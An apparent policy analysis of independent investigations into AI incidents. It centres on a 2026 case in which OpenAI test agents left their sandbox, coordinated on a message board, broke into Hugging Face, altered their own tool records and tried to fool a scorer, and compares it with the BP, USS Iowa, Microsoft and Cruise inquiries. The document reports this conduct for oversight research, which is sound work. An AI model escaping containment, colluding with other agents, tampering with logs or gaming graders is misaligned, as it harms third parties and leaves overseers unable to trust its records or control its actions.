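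Lastly, investigators would judge whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably address the cause. A remedy such as new training may make the bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it. In Anthropic's simulated version of one of its exercises, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the worst incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. That is an improvement, but Anthropic is unsure how concerning the remaining 30 per cent is. A company that sells the newer models isn't the ideal judge of whether they are safe enough.

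To answer all of this, METR says that investigators would need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- search the training data with classifiers, which here means language models with instructions to pick out a certain behaviour
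- for the most thorough inquiries, carry out ablations.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It suggests that narrower inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner.

This description of a good investigation is demanding, but METR presents it as something for AI companies to arrange, and The Decoder reports no call for a law. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) opens by saying that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Painter urged the government and companies to tell the public more about AI capabilities, how well safeguards work and incidents of unwanted behaviour. He also warned that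 agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. More disclosure would help outsiders, but a company could provide it without letting them investigate. Advocates of a mandate can reasonably use METR's framework to specify what an investigation should include, but not as evidence that METR wants a mandate.

### Who asks for compulsion

Arnold and Llerena want a law. Common Dreams reports that they propose a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The body could compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR.

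The proposal also includes limits to protect developers. An investigation would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company didn't face several overlapping inquiries. These limits partly address the industry's worries about secrecy and disruption. A lot would depend on the triggers, since a threshold based on deaths or financial losses would have excluded many of the incidents described so far.

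Before the July break-in, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposed that an independent board investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wanted the board to work alongside a reporting system with both compulsory and voluntary parts.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Sam Altman in September to complain that OpenAI had dictated the terms of METR and Redwood's inquiry. He called for "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing and oversight". The bill he cited would make developers submit information to the Department of Energy before they release an advanced system, which is closer to a pre-release check than to an inquiry into a failure.

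Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who introduced that bill with Blumenthal, also objected to how little OpenAI had let the outsiders examine, and he opened his own investigation. At the September hearing, though, he mostly argued for liability, saying that companies should have to pay when their faulty products hurt people. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence, but its purpose is to decide who owes what, and the parties may settle before anyone has found the cause.

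Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited the break-in when they proposed a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Although a pause might prevent another incident, it wouldn't explain how the break-in happened.

Officials can already compel some evidence, so a company can't refuse all outside scrutiny. For the break-in, Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general in several states. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to evaluate systemic failures with a view to regulation. Arnold and Llerena think the government lacks an agency with both the power to compel evidence and the technical expertise.

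### A public board or accredited private investigators

Some supporters of required investigations would rather have government-licensed private experts do the work. In July 2026, six House members proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, with the Commerce Department accrediting the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act, a bill to license "independent verification organisations" that would evaluate whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds.

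Freedman and Hadfield want to create a market for verification. They argue that steady demand would attract engineers and auditors to the work and give insurers a trusted basis for judging AI risks. In their view, METR, Apollo Research, cybersecurity firms and the large audit firms already have much of the expertise, so a lack of talent isn't the obstacle. If they are right, licensing could put investigators to work faster than a new agency could recruit them. A public board would have to compete with AI companies for the same people, probably on government salaries.

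A public board has no clients to please, while a private evaluator may have business ties to the company it assesses. For example, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A licensing law could forbid such ties, but it would have to do so explicitly.

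The two proposals also cover different jobs. Freedman and Hadfield compare their verifiers to the people who judge whether an aircraft is ready to fly, whether a drug trial is sufficient or whether a company's accounts deserve a clean audit. Their work is closer to a compliance audit, whereas Arnold and Llerena's board would explain a particular failure after it happened. A country could have both, but letting the same verifier do both jobs would be risky. A firm that had approved a developer's safety framework before an incident would have to ask whether its own approval had contributed, and it would have much the same reasons as the developer to keep the scope of the investigation narrow.

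Some proposals would have public bodies work with private experts. Arnold and Llerena's board could hire METR or a similar group. MeriTalk reports that on 30 July a coalition of AI policy, safety and research organisations asked the Trump administration to investigate the Hugging Face break-in together with independent auditors. Under a permanent arrangement of this kind, a public body could set the scope and compel the developer to cooperate, and private experts could read the transcripts and rerun the models.

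## The Hugging Face incident, examined by OpenAI and by outsiders

The July break-in is the closest thing available to a test of what outsiders add to a developer's own analysis. OpenAI published its report on 26 August 2026, the same day the METR and Redwood researchers published theirs. Hugging Face, the victim, had already published its own account.

### One incident, three accounts

The incident began during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A model proves it has succeeded by submitting a "flag", a secret string it should be able to obtain only by attacking the target. Agents left their isolated environment, communicated with one another without permission, broke into Hugging Face and altered some records of their own actions. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI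 never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know whose they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about its internal systems led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later its staff contacted Hugging Face about credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this exchange his favourite detail because it is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face's own records, which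 it could examine without OpenAI's permission, thus helped to establish whose agents had carried out the intrusion.

Hugging Face published its full technical timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The timeline, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, says the company recovered records of about 17,600 actions the intruder took between 9 and 13 July. Most came from logs on an outside server that the agents had used, and the company matched them against its own logs. noze counts 7,677 of those actions on 11 July. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the timeline extremely detailed but pointed out that OpenAI still had to explain how its agents had got out.

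The three accounts cover rather different ground:

| | Hugging Face's timeline | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates covered | 9–13 July | 20 April–20 July, plus later repairs | 26 June–13 July formally, but almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later |
| Questions asked | What did the intruder do? | What happened, why did the safeguards fail, and what would prevent a repeat? | Which models took part, what were their instructions, actions and reasons, did they cooperate or conceal anything, and did the test itself contribute? |
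| Evidence | About 17,600 recovered actions and the company's own logs | Internal logs, test records and training records | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Motive found | Hard to establish from actions alone | Finding the test's solutions | Mainly learning how the test's scorer worked |
| Causes named | The weaknesses that the agents used on their way in | Unsolvable tasks, persistence, messages between agents, habits that training had rewarded, weak isolation | Unsolvable tasks, large budgets, thousands of agents running at once, willingness to help other agents |
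| Remedies | Cutting off the agents' access | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, more alignment training, a reorganised incident response | None, because OpenAI's remedies were out of scope |
| Omissions | Events inside OpenAI | The agents' exact instructions, and a full explanation of how staff handled early warnings | Training, safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry, and events outside the agreed dates |

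### The warnings that only OpenAI examined

OpenAI's account starts almost three months before the break-in. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on a shared server asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May an internal team had seen an agent using this message board, as well as cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

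A month later, on 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July, which led to the 5 July alert and the discovery that agents controlled the server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and closed the routes it knew about before restarting its hacking tests.

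OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point, or did not understand what the agents' communication meant. But its responders had identified the board eight days before the 5 July alert. Perhaps nobody told the leaders, or perhaps someone did and it didn't seem important. Each problem would need a different fix, and the report does not establish which occurred. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

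An outside investigator could have added a good deal here by interviewing the responders and their managers. The METR and Redwood researchers could not, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside their scope, even though both alerts fell within the period they examined. Their summary of the events of early July relies largely on OpenAI's account. But these embarrassing details are public only because OpenAI published them, and an outside team that started with the break-in might never have learned of the alert on 27 June.

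OpenAI was also the only party to look for causes in the models' training. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the model generalised from legitimate training in which working with other agents had been useful. No outsider has checked these trends against the training records.

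This makes one of OpenAI's conclusions hard to assess. It calls the incident an outlier that arose from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. That combination may well have been rare, but OpenAI's chronology records earlier message boards, earlier unauthorised internet access and an earlier takeover of the same server. Several OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. The questions that the outsiders had agreed not to investigate included whether the break-in belonged to a broader pattern.

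The evidence for the remedies also comes from OpenAI, which designed the test after the incident and ran it itself. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, models became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. It also retained outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers and validate key findings. The report does not identify which findings they validated, so readers can't tell which ones deserve more weight.

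### What was new on 26 August

Much was already public when the two reports came out. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI had disclosed the message boards, the events in May and the agents' later attack on its own infrastructure. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) lists as a main takeaway of OpenAI's report that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened. But the talk had already revealed how OpenAI found out, and Willison had written about it on 7 August.

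Some of OpenAI's findings seem to have been new. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This is strong evidence that agents went looking for help after getting stuck. OpenAI could produce these findings because it had the results of all its tests.

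The outsiders mostly added findings about the agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent around a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents that had nearly used up their budgets to run experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing the test but would give the others useful information.

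The agents' reasoning also shows that most of them understood what OpenAI wanted. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then carried on. One agent decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group for permission to e-mail a researcher who owned a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected to manipulating a real person. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

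Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues do not print them either, but they describe the main point, which was that each agent had to use one specified flaw and would fail if it used any other approach. Without that detail, unclear instructions would have been an easy explanation for the whole incident.

All of this was new to the public, but it's much harder to say what was new to OpenAI. Its researchers already had the transcripts, and their impression that agents seldom tried to deceive humans matched what the outsiders found. Even the Black Hat talk doesn't reliably show what OpenAI knew on its own. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the outside inquiry began a week before the talk. She and her colleagues sent OpenAI their first draft on 1 August, four days before the talk. Anything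 OpenAI said after that could have drawn on their work, and OpenAI acknowledges their influence in its final report but doesn't identify which parts they influenced.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The two reports differ most clearly on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and that they attacked Hugging Face to find or steal answers.

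Wijk and colleagues think this explanation misses the main point. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. On this account, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

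As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have had full marks just by submitting the flags. The agents got the idea of the check from the published ExploitGym paper, and being told in their instructions that they would fail for using another approach must have encouraged it. Much of the incident therefore seems to have been an attempt to get past a check that didn't exist.

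The evidence for this motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruits. An AI model read their transcripts and tagged every reason that it found:

- 97 agents wanted access to the scorer or information about it.
- 89 wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts.
- 66 wanted credentials or infrastructure that the group could share.
- 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group.

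When the model had to assign one main reason to each agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60 per cent and solutions or records to about 30 per cent. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Agents that joined at another hour may have had other reasons.

So the figures don't refute OpenAI's explanation, since most of the agents wanted solutions as well. OpenAI's report also describes agents trying to convince the evaluator that they hadn't cheated. But the outsiders' explanation fits the order of events better, because an agent that can already produce the answer has little reason to break into another company to steal it unless it needs something else.

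The outside investigation plausibly corrected OpenAI's account of the cause, but it's hard to find a remedy that changed as a result. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI would want to prevent them from getting access to any. If they were afraid of the scorer, OpenAI might also tell them accurately how they will be graded, or give them an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. OpenAI's plan relies on isolation, monitoring, alignment training and faster incident response, most of which would help with either motive. The plan doesn't mention removing unsolvable tasks from its hacking tests, although both reports treat those tasks as an important cause.

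### Three visits and a check for missing transcripts

The outsiders' findings depended heavily on how much OpenAI let them see, and this changed a lot over three weeks. Wijk and colleagues describe each stage in an appendix:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of relevant activity | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
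| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30 per cent | Types of message and agents' reasoning clearer, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90 per cent | Large joint projects reconstructed, altered records recognised |

The original agreement allowed for only the first visit. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and an incomplete copy of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts. It also supplied the full set of 1.2 million board entries, most of them fragments of files, but not until late on the last day. In their first draft, the researchers warned that they didn't know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

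On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a much fuller set of records, but offered to work without it if their report explained the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer because collecting everything would have taken substantially longer, and it invited them back to work with what they had. If the inquiry had ended after that second visit, it would have been based on 285 transcripts.

OpenAI had found those 285 by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find the agents that did the most obvious damage, but it tends to miss unknown steps, so the researchers needed a way to measure how many other agents took part.

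The researchers checked whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with the message board, where the agents wrote to one another. Each transcript recorded what a single agent had done, so if the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The researchers drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and tried to trace each one to its author.

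The outside investigators sampled 100 messages on their second visit. Of these, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only 3 of the 15 to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced 6. The share traced was therefore 20 or 40 per cent, depending on the search, but a sample of 15 is too small to give much confidence in either figure. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with 2,000 messages, of which around 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced 25 per cent of those. It estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent to allow for matches it had missed.

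OpenAI deserves credit for testing the outsiders' suspicion on a larger sample than theirs, confirming that most of the relevant activity was missing, and then supplying most of it. For the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had dealt with the main board between 7 and 13 July. These brought the total, including the earlier set, to about 1,300.

The researchers then drew another 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them, and linked 6 more to an agent whose transcript they had. Only one message had no identifiable author. (The itemised results add up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.)

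They conclude that agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is probably right, but slightly more confident than this sample alone can support. If the true share were 95 per cent, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one untraceable message about 4 per cent of the time. Their estimate for the activity they could read is lower, at a bit over 90 per cent, because many transcripts had gaps or broke off early.

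The check would also miss any agent that took part in the attack without using the board. Some agents exchanged files elsewhere, though the researchers think these channels carried only a small share of the traffic. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control over the server to delete messages. The researchers think it unlikely that deletions affected their copy much, but they could not rule it out.

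### Why the altered records took so long to find

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain altered tool records, in which the recorded command or result differs from what happened. The researchers recognised this only on their third visit, more than two weeks after they started.

The obvious explanation is that they had too few transcripts before then. The arithmetic doesn't support it. A random selection of 285 transcripts would have contained about

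285 × 96 / 1,300 ≈ 21

altered ones, and the chance of its containing none at all is less than one in a billion.

The 285 were not selected at random, so OpenAI's keywords might have missed the agents that altered their records. But the keywords included the name of the message board where agents shared their methods for altering records, which is some evidence against this. The researchers don't report how many of the 96 transcripts were already among the 285, a number that would largely settle the question.

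The way they searched is a better explanation. On the first visit, an AI model looked for deception in only 10 to 30 transcripts. If 7 per cent of all transcripts contained alterations, a random 10 would include none of those nearly half the time, and a random 30 about one time in ten, so the first search could have missed them by chance. The search on the second visit covered all 285 transcripts, but it looked for attempts to deceive humans or escape their notice, whereas the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer.

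On the third visit, the researchers looked more closely at the results of a deception search and came across altered records that the search had missed. They then searched specifically for tampering and found the 96. Even that search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher.

They had also held the full message board since 31 July, and agents discussed the subject openly there. The messages were hard to follow without the surrounding transcripts, so the extra data surely helped. But more transcripts would have made little difference if nobody had changed the question. An investigation that fixes its questions on the first day, as this one largely did, needs some freedom to follow up unexpected findings.

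All the alterations the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no case in which an agent had erased an earlier entry, though a successful erasure might leave no trace. The alterations still matter because both reports rely on transcripts as evidence of what the agents did.

It also seems to conflict with OpenAI's report, where OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found alterations in the transcripts OpenAI had given them, which they took to be the real record. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to erase earlier entries. A less likely explanation is that OpenAI didn't know about the 96 transcripts, since the researchers had sent it a draft with their new findings on 19 August, a week before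 publication. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's report in advance, so they couldn't ask what the sentence meant.

This is the fact that OpenAI's own inquiry is most likely to have missed. OpenAI researchers told the outsiders that they were running their own searches for severe deception and had found nothing notable so far. But those searches were unfinished, and the researchers might not have counted a few small tests as severe.

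### What the outsiders could not examine

The outside researchers couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody could, for example, replay the incident with solvable tasks to see whether the agents would still have joined in.

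They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI decided what it could provide. They saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt its server on 6 July, and they relied on the company's assurance that they were missing no critical steps between 26 June and that date. Because the transcripts were so long, they had to leave most of the reading to AI models, which often made mistakes.

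The exclusions probably matter more than the missing data. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones in METR's July framework, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was fair, and the researchers pointed partly to a flaw in the test, which other people had designed. Those designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible. The researchers also discussed OpenAI's own choices, such as launching tens of thousands of agents at once and letting some of them run for days.

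The outside inquiry did not cover three of the framework's questions: whether the incident was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what could correct it. METR classes the third as root-cause analysis, according to The Decoder. By that standard, the outside inquiry established what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but only OpenAI attempted a root-cause analysis.

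OpenAI used its right to redact the outsiders' report. It limited the outsiders to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, and they paraphrased others. Their private version had more than 100 direct quotations. OpenAI also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used.

In return, the researchers could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not describe in the text. They wrote that it had not. This is a useful protection, since a company can't delete a damaging conclusion without the investigators saying so. But it covers only what was important to the researchers' own conclusions. Whether training caused the behaviour was out of scope, and a reader interested in that question would care about the missing details.

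The exchange of drafts also affects how much weight to give agreement between the two reports. OpenAI received six versions between 1 and 21 August and commented on their structure, emphasis and tone as well as their accuracy. Both reports conclude that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Their differences over motive and altered records are more informative because they remained after several weeks of contact.

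### The critics and the investigators' reply

Some readers thought the inquiry should not count as independent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, argued that METR and Redwood depend entirely on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents and for free computing. On this view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. The commenter thought the researchers had done a great job under the circumstances and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

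The report had already addressed part of this charge. Wijk and colleagues were unpaid but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders. They still stand by their claims and conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked, and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

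One of the investigators appears to have been more modest about the results, writing in a post archived by The Code that the team gained "some understanding of the events" and a fairly good picture of the agents' reasoning. The investigator also expects such investigations to become harder.

The admission about drafting partly supports the critics, because it means that dependence on OpenAI affected at least the wording. There is little sign that it changed the main findings. The researchers gave a different motive from the one OpenAI gave, and they reported that records had been altered, which seems to contradict OpenAI's account. But neither finding was especially damaging to the company's managers. Judging whether OpenAI should have stopped its hacking tests on 27 June would have been a harder test of the researchers' independence, but the agreed scope did not require it.

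## Other failures examined by both the organisation and outsiders

The Hugging Face break-in is a single case, and the outsiders who studied it had a narrow scope. Some older failures are a better test of what outside investigations add, because in each case the organisation published an explanation, outsiders examined the same events, and later evidence helps to show who was right.

### An explosion that BP first blamed on its staff

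On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

BP set up an investigation team immediately, and its interim *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005) is dated 12 May, seven weeks after the explosion. The team listed four critical factors without which the disaster would not have happened, including the design of the vent stack and the placing of contractors' trailers close to it. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP blames personnel mistakes for refinery explosion* (2005) was therefore a little unfair to BP in summing up the report's conclusion as failures by personnel before and during the start-up. But BP's public comments concentrated on the operators and their supervisors, and the company said it would discipline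 some of them.

The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, was already investigating the accident. In October it named six safety issues in *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005). The first was how close the trailers were to the release. The nearest was 121 feet away, and everyone who died had been in or around the trailers.

Six weeks later BP published its final report, which went much further than the interim one. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) notes that the final report identified system causes. Among other things, BP's team found that refinery managers had not consistently made preventing major accidents a priority, and that staff understood the hazards poorly. The Board's preliminary findings may have prompted BP to examine system causes. But investigators often deal with the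 immediate causes first, so BP's team might have moved on to system causes anyway.

The Board spent nearly two years on its investigation, interviewing 370 witnesses and collecting more than 30,000 documents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of BP. It traced the refinery's decline to budget cuts and production pressure from senior executives, far above the managers whom BP's team had criticised. It also gave more context for the operators' mistakes. Some had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row, and a faulty instrument showed the liquid level falling while the tower filled up. Most people remember the investigation for the phrase quoted in the title of Dittrick (2007), *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

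According to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007), the Board faulted OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, for failing to enforce its own rules on hazardous processes at refineries. OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, but a refinery can have few slips and falls and still be close to an explosion. It would have been very hard for BP to make this criticism while under investigation by OSHA, and OSHA had its own reasons not to make it.

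At the Board's urging, BP appointed and paid for a third group, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, which published its report in January 2007. The panel assessed safety at all five of BP's US refineries but did not investigate the causes of the explosion. It found serious weaknesses across the refineries, which suggests that the problems were not confined to Texas City. It also found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that it had major hazards under control.

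The outsiders mostly extended BP's explanation further up the company and beyond it. They had a wider scope than BP's team and much more time. BP gave the Board documents and interviews voluntarily, although the Board's legal powers must have made refusing less attractive. BP never fully accepted the Board's findings and said it strongly disagreed with many of them.

It is harder to say how much the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's work improved safety. BP had already identified the trailers as a problem, but its findings did not bind other refineries. The Board pressed the whole industry to move or strengthen trailers. Years later, it pointed to the precautions that a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had taken before an explosion there in 2018. The refinery had moved its contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s and, from 2013, required blast-resistant ones during maintenance shutdowns.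 The move probably came before the Texas City explosion, so only the 2013 rule could plausibly have resulted from the Board's work.

### Explanations that did not survive

The Texas City investigators disagreed about how far to trace the causes. In two other cases, outsiders showed that the organisation had no good evidence for the cause it had named.

An explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa killed 47 sailors on 19 April 1989. That September, the US Navy concluded that one of the dead, Clayton Hartwig, had most probably caused it on purpose. The Navy relied on traces of foreign material on the shell, which it took for the remains of a detonator, and on an FBI psychological profile of Hartwig.

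Members of Congress doubted this, and the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Congress's audit office to review the case. The office brought in Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory outside the Navy. Sandia found that cleaning materials, lubricants and seawater could account for the traces. It also found that the loading machinery had pushed the bags of gunpowder too far into the gun. Its experiments suggested that pushing them in too fast could crush and ignite the pellets inside.

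The Navy's earlier tests had not ignited the powder. When the Navy repeated them in May 1990 with Sandia's results in mind, the powder exploded on the eighteenth attempt. It stopped firing guns of that type and reopened its inquiry. In October 1991 the Navy announced that it could not determine the cause and apologised to Hartwig's family.

Sandia had shown that an accident was possible, but not that one had occurred, and the Navy continued to dispute whether the loading machinery had moved fast enough to cause one. Even so, this was a very clear correction, because the Navy had accused a dead man of mass murder on evidence that proved unsound. Sandia reached its finding without secret records, by examining much the same physical evidence as the Navy and taking the possibility of an accident seriously.

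The FBI was also outside the Navy, and it made the error worse. Its analysts worked largely from material supplied by naval investigators, and concluded that Hartwig had killed himself in a place where his death would look like an accident. A House committee asked a panel of psychologists to assess the FBI's profile, and most of them thought it invalid. An outsider who starts from the organisation's theory and files can therefore make a weak explanation look independently confirmed.

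In Microsoft's case, a piece of evidence was missing. In 2023 hackers linked to China read e-mail belonging to 22 organisations, including the US State Department. They had obtained a signing key, a secret code that let them forge proof that a user had logged in. The State Department noticed the intrusion first and told Microsoft.

In September 2023 Microsoft gave what it considered the most probable explanation of how the hackers had got the key. A program had crashed in 2021, the automatic record of the crash had accidentally included the key, and the hackers had probably taken that record through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it no longer had logs to prove the theft.

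The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included private security experts, examined the intrusion in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It found that Microsoft had never located a crash record containing the key. Microsoft admitted to the panel in November 2023 that its explanation was inaccurate, but corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the panel had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Nobody outside the hackers' group is known to have found out how they got the key.

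The panel therefore rejected one proposed cause without finding another. It did better at explaining why the stolen key was so useful. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it, but stopped replacing keys of this kind in 2021 after the manual replacement process contributed to a large outage. The panel also asked other big cloud companies how they managed their keys, and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked. Microsoft's engineers knew their system far better than the panel did, but they could not easily have obtained this information from their competitors.

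The panel could not compel evidence, but Microsoft cooperated. After the review, the company's president accepted responsibility for the failings it described, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. But Microsoft had started its security reforms in November 2023, so the panel can't be credited with all of them.

### What outsiders confirmed at Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

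Cruise's first public account described the collision and the taxi's hard braking but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which accused Cruise of withholding this part, suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars because it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should stay still.

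Cruise had by then hired two outside firms. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the taxi's behaviour, and its results came out in January 2024. It found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. Exponent explained the chain of errors in more detail than the recall notice had, but largely confirmed the fault that Cruise had already identified and repaired.

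The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with officials. It interviewed 88 people and collected more than 200,000 documents, including internal messages of the kind that OpenAI's embedded assessors will not be able to read. It found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators and city officials the next day. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators, but thought the evidence did not establish that staff had meant to mislead anyone.

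In November 2024 federal prosecutors obtained an admission from Cruise that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That conclusion is harsher than Quinn Emanuel's, but it doesn't prove that the firm went easy on its client. A company may accept an unflattering statement to avoid a trial, and a false report from a company doesn't settle what each employee intended. Still, Cruise was paying the firm, and the firm's conclusion was milder on intent, the question on which Cruise had most to lose.

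The outside work probably affected who ran the company, but it contributed little to the software repair. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and nine other senior people left in December after an early review of the company's response.

### Anthropic's second look, and METR's unfinished one

In July, Anthropic explained Claude's break-ins by saying that the model had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It later withdrew this explanation without being forced to by an outsider. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes the experiments that undermined it.

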